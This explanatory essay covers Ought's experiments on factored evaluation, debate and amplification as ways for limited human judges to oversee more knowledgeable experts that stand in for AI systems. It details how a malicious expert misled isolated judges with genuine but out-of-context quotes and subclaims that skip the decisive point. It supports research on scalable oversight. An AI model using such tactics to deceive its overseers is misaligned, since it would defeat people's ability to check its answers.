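# Ought's experiments on judging arguments one step at a time

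## What Ought wanted to test, and its 2019 game with a dishonest expert

Between 2018 and 2020 Ought, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, ran experiments on dividing intellectual work among people who each see only a small part of it. In the main experiments, some participants read a whole text and made claims about it, while others, who saw only a few lines, had to decide what to believe. Ought wanted to know whether many such narrow judgments, combined, would identify the truth. The participants who had read the text stood in for future AI systems that know more than their overseers, and the others stood in for the overseers.

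The problem behind Ought's experiments arises with human experts as well as with AI. In a June 2019 talk, Ought's founder and president, Andreas Stuhlmüller, illustrated it with someone who wears glasses and is considering laser eye surgery. Plenty of experts could help, but suppose they care only about the score the asker gives their answer, which could be a payment for a human expert or a reward signal in training for a machine. The problem is how to arrange the exchange so that these experts are as helpful as experts who wanted to help. Judging the answers by their results doesn't work when the results are ten years off and hard to interpret, as they often are when a donor chooses which causes to support. Judging the experts' reasoning is not much better, since they know more than the asker. And if the asker simply rewards the answer that looks best, the experts will give answers that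 look good but may not be helpful.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, sat on Ought's board and donated to it. In 2019 he asked whether the person who wants work done could divide the evaluation of that work into smaller pieces, give each piece to other experts, and reward good work on the pieces by the same mechanism.

### Two proposals that need small checks to add up

Debate is a proposal to train AI systems by having two of them argue before a judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version, in which both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human reads the exchange and picks the winner. In the paper's example, one debater proposes a vacation in Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited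 service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or February temperatures. If both debaters are strong, each has chosen the line of argument most likely to win, so the outcome is also evidence about the arguments they didn't make. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, a claim the paper left to be tested by experiment. Researchers are still testing the proposal. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by debate with a weaker AI as the judge.

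In amplification (in full, iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA), a person and an AI system work together rather than compete. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) call the person H and the AI system X in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. H breaks a hard question into subquestions, gives each to a copy of X, and combines the results into an answer. The developers then train X to give the team's answer without the intermediate steps, and the improved X joins H for the next round. At the start X answers at random and H does all the work. Later the team can answer questions that neither H nor a single copy of X could answer alone. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates this with network security. Nobody can assess the defense of a large network at a glance, but a person can split the job into attacks on the servers,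 attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and keep splitting until the questions are small enough to judge, such as whether a line in a log file looks suspicious.

That example assumes that people can split up the big task and that they can do the smallest pieces. Christiano and colleagues trained X on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph, with a hand-written program in place of H. They stated explicitly that this gave no evidence about whether humans can split up interesting real-world tasks.

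Ought took up that open question under the name factored cognition, which means solving a hard task by splitting it into small pieces, each done by someone who sees little of the rest. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You can answer some questions in 15 minutes at a computer. Suppose that in that time you could also hand out up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of whom could hand out 100 more. The question is what you still couldn't solve. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* lists some of the easy pieces, such as reading three sentences and saying whether the first two imply the third, or finding one way in which the first step of a plan could go wrong. The doubt is whether such pieces can be combined to solve the hard task. In a talk also called *Factored Cognition* (2018), Stuhlmüller said this seemed especially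 hard for problems that people normally solve by learning concepts over a long time. A reader halfway through a math textbook has built up concepts and habits from the easier exercises, and it was not clear to Stuhlmüller how a crowd of strangers with 15 minutes each would replace them.

Amplification clearly depends on the subanswers combining into a good answer. If H combines them sensibly and the result is still bad, X learns the bad answer. Debate has a similar dependence, but it is easier to miss because the judge usually reads the whole exchange. That exchange is one path through a much larger tree of possible arguments, and the judge has to be able to trust that whoever wins on that path deserves to win the question. Irving and colleagues describe a case where this trust is justified. Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to some large number, and how many of them are in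 the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false too, and Bob says which. She divides that half again, and so on down to a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime, yet an honest Bob will catch any lie about the total.

Ordinary arguments have no such guarantee. Irving and colleagues themselves worried about a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still reach the right verdict, but they thought human judges working this way "may be weaker or more error prone."

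Because this depends on people's abilities, researchers can study whether people are good enough at it before the AI systems exist. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued for doing so with humans in all the roles, and named Ought's project as earlier work of this kind. They guessed that debate would correct judges' biases if the judges were above a certain level of ability, and worsen them otherwise. There was also little choice but to use humans at the time, because language models were still weak. Ought built a system on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, that split multi-part factual questions and looked up the parts on Google, and it answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

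### From producing answers to checking them

Ought's first experiments were in factored generation, or splitting up the work of producing an answer. In late 2018 it held seven one-hour online sessions with 7 to 10 participants each. Nearly all the sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split up, so the groups finished only a few. Ought meant the sessions mainly as practice in running such experiments, and said tentatively that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard." It also came to think that limiting participants' time, usually to 90 seconds a turn, made them frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write would work better.

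In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of checking an answer that someone else has produced. For example, if the question is "What are all of the nouns in the sentence below?", a participant in factored generation has to list the nouns, while a participant in factored evaluation chooses between two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat."

Ought gave four reasons for the change in an update of October 2019:

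1. If experts can already produce good answers, there is no point in rebuilding their ability out of small pieces. This applies above all to machine learning systems trained on whole tasks, provided someone can evaluate what they produce.
2. Checking is often easier than doing. It takes less work to confirm that a Sudoku solution is correct than to find it.
3. Factored generation needs enormous trees of subquestions for any task of interest. Ought could prune them by letting fully informed participants answer whole subtrees, and by letting adversaries choose which parts to expand, with a win for an adversary who found a case where splitting fails. But an experiment with informed experts and adversaries in it is already close to factored evaluation.
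4. A demonstration gives an AI system something to imitate, but no measure of how bad a near miss is. A system that can't imitate exactly needs one, and a judge who picks the better of two answers supplies it in the form of a reward.

These arguments are not equally strong. Sudoku is an unusually favorable example, because anyone can check a finished grid against the rules without trusting the person who filled it in, but a judge who isn't allowed to read the text has no such test. The point about trees is weaker than it looks, as the game would show. The point about reward is the most specific to training AI, and it holds however large the trees get. Ought saw the switch as provisional and expected working systems to combine generation and evaluation, or to use something else with the advantages of both.

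In the new setup, one worker would be trying to deceive, whereas in *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* Ought had assumed that every worker was trying to help.

### How the game worked

The texts were album reviews from the music magazine Pitchfork, and the root question, at the top of the tree, was what the reviewer thinks of the album. Ought created the gap in knowledge between expert and overseer artificially, by showing the review to the experts but not to the judge.

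1. Two experts read the whole review and each proposes an answer. One expert is honest. The other is malicious, and writes an answer that is wrong but sounds plausible.
2. A judge has to pick the honest answer. The judge can read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so never sees the whole review.
3. Before deciding, the judge may put up to six questions to the experts.
4. Each of these questions starts a new game. The experts again give an honest answer and a malicious one, and a different judge has to choose between them by the same process.
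5. The process stops where a judge chooses without asking anything further.

Neither expert can lie about a quote or about its position in the review. Without such a rule, the judge would have nothing to check the experts' claims against. Irving and colleagues had set the same requirement for debate, since it is useless to argue over whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. But an expert can still lie about what the words of the review mean.

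Stuhlmüller's talk gives an example of the method working, from a version of the game that used a Wikipedia article. The article is about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice mixed with wood pulp. The judge has to decide whether the approach had fundamental problems or could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The two answers look about equally good to someone who has never heard of the project. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and learns that the television program *MythBusters* built a boat from the material. Further questions lead to a narrower one, whether the program's makers doubted that a full-size ship would work. The judge can answer that without knowing the subject, because a quote from the article shows that they built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build a carrier.

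Errors can travel up the tree by the same route. In an invented example, a review contains the sentences "Nobody else is making records like this. There is a reason for that." The honest expert answers the root question by saying that the reviewer dislikes the album, and the malicious expert says that the reviewer admires it, with reservations. The judge asks what the reviewer thinks of the band's originality. The malicious expert quotes both sentences accurately and explains that the "reason" is the band's rare talent. The honest expert replies that the reviewer is being sarcastic. A second judge, who sees little besides these two readings, picks the malicious expert's without asking anything more. The first judge then takes it as settled that the reviewer admires the band's originality. If that were true, the malicious answer to the root question would be more likely, so the first judge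 reasons correctly from a false premise and picks the wrong answer.

According to Stuhlmüller, the honest expert's instructions were to be as accurate and honest as possible. The malicious expert won by getting the judge to accept an answer that anyone who read the entire article would clearly see was wrong. As of June 2019, only the malicious expert could earn a reward, and Ought relied on the honest one "just doing the right thing." This made the game an imperfect model of debate, in which both sides play to win.

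### What Ought had learned by October 2019

By October more than 60 people were taking part, for a total of over 150 hours a week. Ought had hoped that, with clear rules and feedback, good ways of questioning the experts would emerge as more people tried to win, but they did not. Participants found tactics that suited these particular rules and Pitchfork reviews, which was reasonable, but Ought wanted methods that would carry over to open-ended questions. Its own staff also struggled to find good strategies. Ought concluded that the problem needed focused work by a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic.

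Four of the strategies so far seemed worth recording:

- *Claim Validation*, by Erol Can Akbaba, splits each answer into separate claims and has the experts give evidence for each, and argue about whose evidence is better.
- *Malicious Credences*, by Liam Donovan, asks the experts how probable it is that each answer is the better one, which parts of it are likely to mislead, and what evidence would do most to change the judge's mind.
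- *What procedure should I use?*, by Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, has the judge always ask the experts how to decide between the answers, and then do as they say.
- *Factored Justification*, by Saunders, and the similar *Factored Explanation*, by Mati Roy, have the experts lay out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in levels and in a standard format, for the judges to check.

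Ought thought that all four had promise but that none was sufficient alone. A malicious expert can lie about probabilities, as it can about anything except quotes. When asked for a procedure, the malicious expert will propose a bad one, and another judge still has to tell it apart from the good one. Laying out the whole argument in advance at least gives the judges something fixed to examine, and it is the closest of the four to what Ought tried next.

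Even skilled judges also sometimes misread a question or a passage and chose the wrong answer, which could let the malicious expert win. As a made-up example, suppose each judge is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and the root answer is right only if all 42 judgments below it are. The chance of a right answer is then about 12% (0.95 to the power of 42). The chance is higher in real trees because many subquestions don't affect the result, though a malicious expert will target those that do. Ought's remedy was ensembling, or giving the same subtask to several people and letting them vote. With a majority vote of three judges on each question, the 12% in the example rises to about 74%. This gain depends on the errors being independent, so voting helps against lapses of attention but does little against a lie that would fool most people.

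The trees were also too big. If every judge used all six questions, three levels would contain 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 subquestions. In practice people asked far fewer, but the trees were still hard to manage. The worst one that Ought reported had 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, shared among 22 participants, and after more than two months it had not produced an answer to the root question. A tree that never finishes can't show whether a strategy leads to the right answer. Oversized trees were also part of the reason Ought had left factored generation, and ensembling makes the problem worse because every vote needs more people.

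Ought's response was a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and malicious experts agree on a single path down the tree and dispute only the answers along it. Everywhere else, each accepts the other's answer. A tree with three levels then has three disputed subquestions instead of a possible 258. This makes the game similar to debate, where one line of argument represents the whole tree, and the same condition applies. Irving and colleagues count a single path as evidence only if sufficiently strong opponents chose it. An honest expert who misjudges which branch is decisive may concede the point that would have exposed the lie.

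For the method to succeed, judges would have to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. Ought said in October 2019 that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably on these reading questions. It gave no success rate, so the game is poor evidence either way about whether the method works. Ought stopped relying on participants to discover strategies through play. Instead, its staff would devise strategies and test them in smaller parts, beginning with trees of a single layer. That decision led to the study of arguments about film reviews that Ought (2020) published in January.

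## The 2020 film-review study: design and results

In the film-review study, Ought removed the questions that had made the 2019 game so hard to finish. An expert wrote out the argument in advance, in a standard format with at most five steps, and each judge assessed one step without seeing the others. Because the arguments were so short, the judges always reached a verdict, and Ought could finally count how often the verdicts were right. William Saunders, Ben Rachbach, Owain Evans, Jungwon Byun and Stuhlmüller did the research in 2019, the year Ought finished its factored evaluation experiments, and published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

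### Building and judging a claim tree

For each trial, an expert read a randomly chosen review from film critic Roger Ebert's website and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% confident that the claim was true or at least 90% confident that it was false. In either case, the expert argued for the claim by building a claim tree, in which subclaims support the root claim and quotes from the review support the subclaims. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttal quotes meant to undermine each step, for instance by showing that a supporting quote was out of context. Both true and false claims got rebuttals, so judges could not tell whether a claim was true just from the presence of a rebuttal.

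Ought prepared each tree at three depths. A depth-0 tree contains only the root claim. Depth 1 adds quotes for and against the claim, and depth 2 puts subclaims between the claim and the quotes. Depth 0 served as a control, because judges who see only the claim should do no better than chance unless the wording of the claims reveals the answer.

In one depth-2 tree, the root claim (in a simplified wording) was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its four subclaims were that the reviewer

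- emphasizes the film's political statements about Chinese history,
- emphasizes its criticism of Chinese Communism,
- describes its politically charged reception, and
- is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

This tree has five steps. In four of them, a judge sees one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and gives the probability that the subclaim is true. In the fifth, a judge sees the root claim, all four subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and gives the probability that the root claim is true, assuming that the subclaims are true. For example, this judge takes it as given that the reviewer was excited about the film's spread, and decides only whether that excitement, together with the other three subclaims, makes the root claim likely. At least four people judged each step and explained their judgments in writing.

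Only the experts were supposed to see the whole argument. Ought considered this the main difference from debate, where judges usually read everything. The task also differed from the 2019 game because the judges had to estimate how likely a single claim was to be true, rather than compare rival answers.

### From probabilities to a verdict

Ought first combined the judgments on each step into one number by taking a percentile of them. If four judges give 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. This is a quarter of the way along the three gaps between the numbers, which is three-quarters of the way from 10% to 20%. The 50th percentile is the median, and a very low percentile is close to the figure given by the most doubtful judge.

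The second setting is a threshold. A step counts as valid if its combined figure is above the threshold. Ought uses "valid" to mean that the conclusion is likely given the evidence shown, not that it follows logically. In a made-up example, four judges give the subclaim about Chinese Communism 25%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The 25th percentile is about 51%, so the step just passes a threshold of 50%.

Finally, under the weakest-link rule, a claim counts as true only if every step in its tree is valid. The quotes are genuine, so if each subclaim follows from its quotes and the root claim follows from the subclaims, the root claim must be true. A false root claim therefore has at least one invalid step, and the judges of that step can cause the claim to be rejected even if the argument convinces everyone else. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, the procedure accepted the false claim about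 the banned film because the judges overlooked a gap between the subclaims and the root claim.

The rule can reject many true claims. Suppose a true claim has four sound steps, and the judges pass each sound step 80% of the time, independently. All four pass only 41% of the time (0.8 to the power of 4), so the procedure rejects most such claims. Now suppose a false claim has three sound steps and one bad one, which the judges pass 30% of the time. It gets through about 15% of the time. If each argument had only one step, the judges would accept the true claim 80% of the time and the false one 30% of the time. The three extra steps therefore cut the acceptance of true claims by about half without improving the ratio of true to false claims accepted. Splitting up an argument helps only if it makes the bad step easier to catch than it would be in the whole argument.

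The rule also doesn't account for how doubts add up. If a root claim depends on four independent subclaims that are each 70% likely, each clears a 50% threshold, but the chance that all four are true is 24%.

### Accuracy at the three depths

Ought built 51 trees about 51 reviews, and 49 of the trees had at least four judgments on every step. The root claim was true in 24 of these 49 trees and false in the other 25. Participants made 2,722 judgments: 826 on the bare claims, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2. The depth-2 trees had 207 steps in total, about four per tree, and each step received an average of 7.5 judgments.

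Three measures describe how well the procedure did. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, so it falls when the procedure accepts false claims (false positives). Recall is the share of true claims that the procedure accepts, so it falls when the procedure rejects true ones (false negatives). Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Ought cared most about avoiding false positives, so for each depth it looked for the percentile and threshold that gave the highest recall while keeping precision above 80%.

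| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

At depth 2, the best-fitting setting accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. If Ought had fixed the setting in advance, this would be strong evidence that the judges could tell good arguments from bad, because someone who picked 11 of the 49 claims at random would get at least 10 true ones less than once in 500 tries. But the setting is extreme because, with seven or eight judgments on a step, the 1st percentile is almost the same as the lowest judgment. A single judge who put the probability well below 23% would therefore normally be enough to reject the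 claim. The average depth-2 tree collected about 32 judgments, and nearly any one of them could lead to rejection in this way.

The depth-0 judges had no evidence, but after the same fitting they score 55% for accuracy and 100% for precision. The precision is perfect because they accepted only two claims, both of which were true. Two claims picked at random would both be true about a quarter of the time. A procedure that rejected every claim would score 51% for accuracy. Before any fitting, these judges were guessing. Their median probability was 50% for both true and false claims, and when participants had to choose between "true" and "false", they got 20 of the 51 claims right. The control therefore worked, since judges could not tell from the claims alone which were true. The 69% accuracy at depth 2 should be compared with this 55%, a difference of about seven trees.

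The difference between depths 1 and 2 is smaller still. The depth-0 and depth-1 figures cover all 51 trees, although Ought described its analysis as restricted to 49. On the same 49 trees, depth 2 would have been right about one to three more claims than depth 1, depending on how depth 1 did on the two extra trees. Ought acknowledged that the results don't show whether the two depths differ significantly. This is a serious gap, because the case for splitting arguments up depends on deeper trees handling claims that shallow ones can't. An accuracy of 65% at depth 1, after fitting, also falls short of the robust guarantees that Ought had planned to obtain at each stage in *What we do and why* (2019).

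### Disagreement among the judges

The good results at depth 2 also depend heavily on the choice of percentile and threshold. Ought gave three other settings for comparison. The numbers of claims in the table below are calculated from the percentages it published.

| Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
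| 1st | 29% | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 90% | 38% | 67% |
| 25th | 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 60% | 50% | 59% |
| 50th | 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 60% | 25% | 55% |

For the 25th percentile, Ought's own list of errors has nine false positives rather than eight. Taking the median judge and requiring 75% confidence gets 55% of the claims right, the same as the fitted score of judges who had seen no evidence. A precision of 60% is also unimpressive when 49% of the claims were true. Yet the last two settings would both have seemed reasonable in advance, and requiring 75% confidence from the median judge sounds more natural than giving nearly every judge a veto.

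The settings matter this much because the judges disagreed so widely. If everyone who saw a step gave it about the same probability, every percentile would produce about the same number. But the made-up judges from earlier gave their step 25%, 60%, 70% and 90%, so the result depends on the settings. At the 1st percentile, the step passes with a threshold of 23% but fails with one of 29%. It passes at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, and fails at the median with a threshold of 75%. Ought found that people who looked at the same few lines often came to very different conclusions. It had expected occasional errors that combining judgments would smooth out.

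The judges also leaned toward believing what they read. For most steps the average judgment was above 50%, even where the expert thought the claim or subclaim was false. Some true claims seemed obviously true to everyone, but no false claim seemed obviously false to everyone, and the experts thought their false claims were easier to see through than the judges did. This helps explain why such a low percentile worked best. If most judges rate most claims "probably true", their approval is weak evidence, and a strong doubt is more informative. Averaging the judgments for each step would have let more false claims through.

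One comparison does not depend on the extreme setting. Ought took the 25th percentile for every step and looked at the weakest step in each tree. That step was below 25% in 9 of the 25 trees for false claims, compared with 1 of the 24 trees for true claims. So the judges found bad steps in some of the false arguments, which the whole method relies on them to do, but they missed many others. A threshold of 25% would have accepted 23 of the 24 true claims, but also 16 of the 25 false ones.

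Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, and repeated Ought's summary that the method was "brittle" in its current form, even for arguments of one to five steps. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who commented on the announcement, did not find the experiments very conclusive. That seems right. They provide some evidence that isolated judges can do better than chance, but very little about how much better.

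### Limits of the design

Ought listed most of the study's weaknesses itself. The most serious is that it chose the percentiles and thresholds after seeing the data. It had set a threshold beforehand, based on earlier work, but found the new setup too different for it to be useful. Whole-number percentiles and thresholds alone allow about 10,000 combinations, and though many give the same verdicts, the best will look good partly by luck. Choosing the settings on half of the trees and testing them on the other half would give some idea of how much luck was involved. Ought published the full dataset, so others can try this, although two dozen trees would still leave a wide margin of error.

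The number of judgments per step also varied, with a minimum of four. The rule depended on the lowest judgment, and the lowest of twelve will usually be lower than the lowest of four, so a step could fail simply because more people had judged it.

The source of the claims is another problem. Each claim and its tree were written by the same expert, and these experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the experiment. They were told to choose the claims that depth-2 trees would support best. Because the trees were so small, the claims also had to stay close to the text, so the results may not apply to claims that need longer chains of inference. Ought replied that the ambiguous performance at least suggests it had not happened to pick convenient claims. That is a fair point, but Ought also raised the possibility that untrained experts are worse at arguing for false claims than for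 true ones. In that case the judges may have been detecting clumsy arguments, and experts who were better at arguing for false claims would have deceived them more often.

Two of the flaws, the instruction about choosing claims and the unequal amounts judges had to read, favored depth 2 over depth 1. A depth-1 judge saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and 200 of rebuttals, while a depth-2 judge of the root claim saw up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals. Some of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information, so the real advantage was smaller. Even with this help, depth 2 did not clearly beat depth 1. Ought thought the two depths might be too close together for a difference to appear.

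The judges were also not always as isolated as the design required, because the participant pool was small and many people judged several steps of the same tree. Ought avoided this where it could, and no participant saw both the depth-1 and depth-2 versions of a tree. Ought also asked participants whether earlier steps had given them context, and discarded their judgments if they said yes. But this check relied on participants noticing what had influenced them. Any influence they missed could have made the method look better than it would with judges who saw only one step.

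Ought also changed the instructions slightly while collecting data, but doubted that this had affected the results. It took the wide disagreement as a sign that the task was not clear enough, and suggested that a future study might start with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. Anyone can also check the right answer in arithmetic, whereas the standard of truth for each claim in the film-review study was the opinion of the expert who had written it.

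## How false claims got past the judges

Judges who saw only one step were often misled. To find out how, Ought reviewed the wrongly judged claims one by one. It used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50% instead of the best-fitting setting, which had let through only one false claim. With this setting, the procedure accepted 12 of the 24 true claims and 9 of the 25 false ones, so only 57% of the claims it accepted were true. The precision that Ought published for this setting implies eight false positives instead of nine, perhaps because the weakest step of one tree came out at exactly 50%.

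Ought listed each of the nine trees under every cause that seemed to have contributed substantially to the error:

| Cause | False positives affected |
|---|---|
| Judges overlooked that key evidence was missing | 8 |
| Individual steps were too complex | 8 |
| The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 |
| The root claim was not necessarily false | 3 |
| The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 |

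Seven of the nine trees had both missing evidence and overly complex steps. But these counts reflect Ought's impressions, and Ought looked for causes only where the verdict was wrong. The 16 false claims that the procedure rejected may have had equally complex steps. If so, complexity would not explain why the other nine got through.

The judges may not have been wrong in the three trees whose root claim was not necessarily false. Without those trees, the procedure accepted 6 of 22 false claims, or 27% instead of 36%. The 27% may be a little too low, because the 22 could still include rejected claims that were also doubtful. Ought did not report how many there were.

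### Quotes that mislead out of context

Every quote in a claim tree was genuine, but a genuine quote can support a false claim. Ought described this with two probabilities, where S is the false claim, q is a short quote and t is the whole review. The claim is more likely true than not given only the quote (P(S | q) > 0.6), but very likely false given the whole review (P(S | q, t) < 0.1).

In one tree, the claim (again simplified) was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotes, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats." The reviewer was calling immature people in their twenties "kids" and "brats," but a judge who sees only the quotes can easily take those words literally.

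If the quotes make a claim 60% likely, a judge is right to answer 60%, which is enough to pass the step. More judges wouldn't help, because they would all lack the same context.

The rebuttal was supposed to supply that context, but it could be only 200 characters long, and a review might have 5,000. Sometimes a quote of 300 characters would have been enough. In other cases the clues were scattered through the review. For example, one of the activists is a college graduate, but that alone doesn't show how old the others are. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the supporting quote makes a claim 70% likely, and five hints elsewhere in the review each halve the odds. Someone who reads all five will put the claim at about 7%, but a judge who sees only one of them in the rebuttal will put it at 54%, and the step still passes.

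A well-chosen quote can make a false conclusion likely, which makes the step valid in Ought's sense. This is a problem for the weakest-link rule, which relies on every false claim having at least one invalid step. A tree for a false claim may contain no step that its judges should reject, and whether they reject the claim then depends entirely on the rebuttal. Ought said that many claims had this structure, although it listed ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause in only three of the false positives.

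### Subclaims that leave out the decisive point

The argument about the film banned in China failed in the step from the subclaims to the root claim. The root claim was that the reviewer was excited about the spread of the film's political statement, but the fourth subclaim was only that the reviewer was excited about the film's spread. The reviewer was excited about the spread of its artistic take on history. None of the subclaims connected the excitement to the film's politics, but the fourth is easy to read that way next to three political subclaims, and the judges overlooked the gap.

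The judge of this step had a better chance of catching the error than the judges in the "high-school activists" example, because the gap between the root claim and the subclaims was visible in the wording. A judge who compared them closely could notice that being glad a film has spread is different from being glad its political statement has spread.

The judge needed to be told that none of the subclaims specified which aspect of the film the reviewer was glad to see spread. The rebutter could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, which was written before the argument. At best, the rebutter could have quoted praise for the film's artistry, but a judge could have accepted that and still supposed that the reviewer welcomed the spread of the film's politics too.

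Ought found unjustified leaps of this kind in several trees. It also conceded that many steps still required judges to do complicated work, such as weighing subtle details of a claim's wording or working out how a rebuttal related to the evidence. Factored cognition is supposed to make each step easy, so to the extent that these steps were hard, the study tested judges on arguments that had not been broken down far enough.

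### Why true claims failed

Evidence spread over a long passage also made true claims hard to defend. In 6 of the 12 false negatives, the evidence was too ambiguous or indirect to fit into a convincing small tree. In Ought's example, a review of a film about a woman named Ruth has a paragraph on the indignities she puts up with, including an old racist at the nursing home where she works, a pickup truck belching smoke in traffic, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of the novel she is reading. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but no single sentence says so, and a judge who saw only 200 characters of it would learn little more than one of these incidents.

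Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the false negatives. They gave too little clear evidence, worded the claim badly, or made a subclaim too specific. Under the weakest-link rule, an overly specific subclaim can cause the procedure to reject a true claim that didn't need it. For example, an expert might argue that a reviewer liked the acting, which is true, using the subclaim that the reviewer thought the lead gave the best performance of the year. If the quotes show only warm praise for the lead, the judges will rightly reject the subclaim, and the procedure will reject the root claim as a result.

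In five of the false negatives, it was unclear whether the root claim was true. With the three doubtful false positives, that makes 8 of the 21 errors, even though the experts were supposed to be at least 90% confident in every case. Some of the judgments counted as errors may therefore have been correct.

### Was the narrow view to blame?

The errors show that judges who see only one step can be misled, but we can't tell whether the limited view was the cause, because no group of judges saw a whole depth-2 tree for comparison.

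Two more groups of judges would have helped explain why false claims were accepted. One would have seen the complete tree, with all its subclaims, quotes and rebuttals, but not the review. If these judges had also believed the claim about the banned film, judging steps in isolation would not have been the main problem. The other group would have read the entire review. If they had often disagreed with the expert about whether a claim was true, the claims would have been too unclear. Reading a film review takes only a few minutes, but anyone who had read one could no longer judge steps from its tree, and Ought was already short of participants.

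Without these comparisons, the two examples are the best evidence of how much it mattered that judges saw only their own step, and they differ. The judges of the "high-school activists" did not have the review, so seeing the other steps would have helped them only if quotes elsewhere in the tree happened to mention the activists' ages. Isolation may have mattered more with the banned film, because the judge of the root claim did not see the quotes behind the fourth subclaim, which might have shown what the reviewer was excited about. But a careful judge could have found the gap without those quotes.

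Judges of depth-1 arguments saw the whole argument, because it had only one step. After fitting, they were slightly less accurate than the depth-2 judges. This suggests that isolation was not the main difficulty, but the evidence is weak because the depth-1 arguments left out the subclaims. Judges who saw a complete depth-2 tree might have done better than either group.

### Remedies that Ought did not test

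Ought's most promising proposal was to let rebuttals be claims, each with its own supporting quotes and open to rebuttal in turn. A rebutter could then have told the judge what was missing from the argument about the banned film. In the other example, the rebutter could have claimed that the activists are in their twenties and supported this with several quotes from different parts of the review. But rebutters would no longer be limited to genuine quotes. They also had to rebut true claims, and could allege a gap in a sound argument. Judges would then have to decide whether the gap was real, which they had already found difficult.

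Ought also proposed larger trees, to make each step simpler and leave more room for indirect evidence. Larger trees would help with a passage like the one about Ruth only if the passage's overall effect can be divided among many small steps. They also make the weakest-link rule harder to satisfy. Suppose every claim rests on four subclaims, and judges pass each sound step 95% of the time, independently. A depth-2 tree has 5 steps, and a true claim with a sound tree gets through 77% of the time. A depth-3 tree has 21 steps, and the figure falls to 34%. Ought hoped that depth-5 trees would eventually settle a wider range of claims than depth-2 trees, and that the method would work for claims about whole collections of books. With four subclaims at every level, a depth-5 tree has 341 steps, so it would need far more reliable judges or a rule that lets a claim survive a few rejected steps.

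The remaining proposals were more ordinary: several people would review each root claim before anyone built a tree for it, and others would check the trees and rebuttals. Judges would get clearer instructions, more practice and feedback, and some training in figurative language. Checking the root claims seems the most clearly worthwhile, because many errors involved claims of doubtful truth, but it would improve the measurement rather than the method. Ought had not tried any of its remedies, so it said it couldn't be confident they would work.

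### From film reviews to Elicit

Around 2023, Wei Dai asked in a comment on Evans's announcement whether this was Ought's last report on its factored cognition experiments. Ought had talked about doing more, but Wei Dai could find nothing more recent, and asked what had happened and what it implied for the viability of this approach to alignment.

Stuhlmüller had already given part of the answer in August 2022, when Ought took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ought was by then building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and someone asked why it was developing a product instead of working directly on alignment. One reason Stuhlmüller gave was Ought's experience with its early experiments. Choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism (the procedure for splitting up the work). Ought could have used essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasting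 questions. When an experiment failed, it was hard to tell whether the mechanism didn't work or a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. The findings seemed to depend heavily on assumptions about the task, and Stuhlmüller thought they were unlikely to hold up in real use. With a product, Ought at least knew which tasks mattered.

That account fits the film-review study well, because the errors there could have come from the judges' isolation, the complexity of the steps or the vagueness of the claims. Stuhlmüller also attributed the change to the team's liking for building things, the better feedback it got from a product, and the need for alignment research to move from theory to practice at some point.

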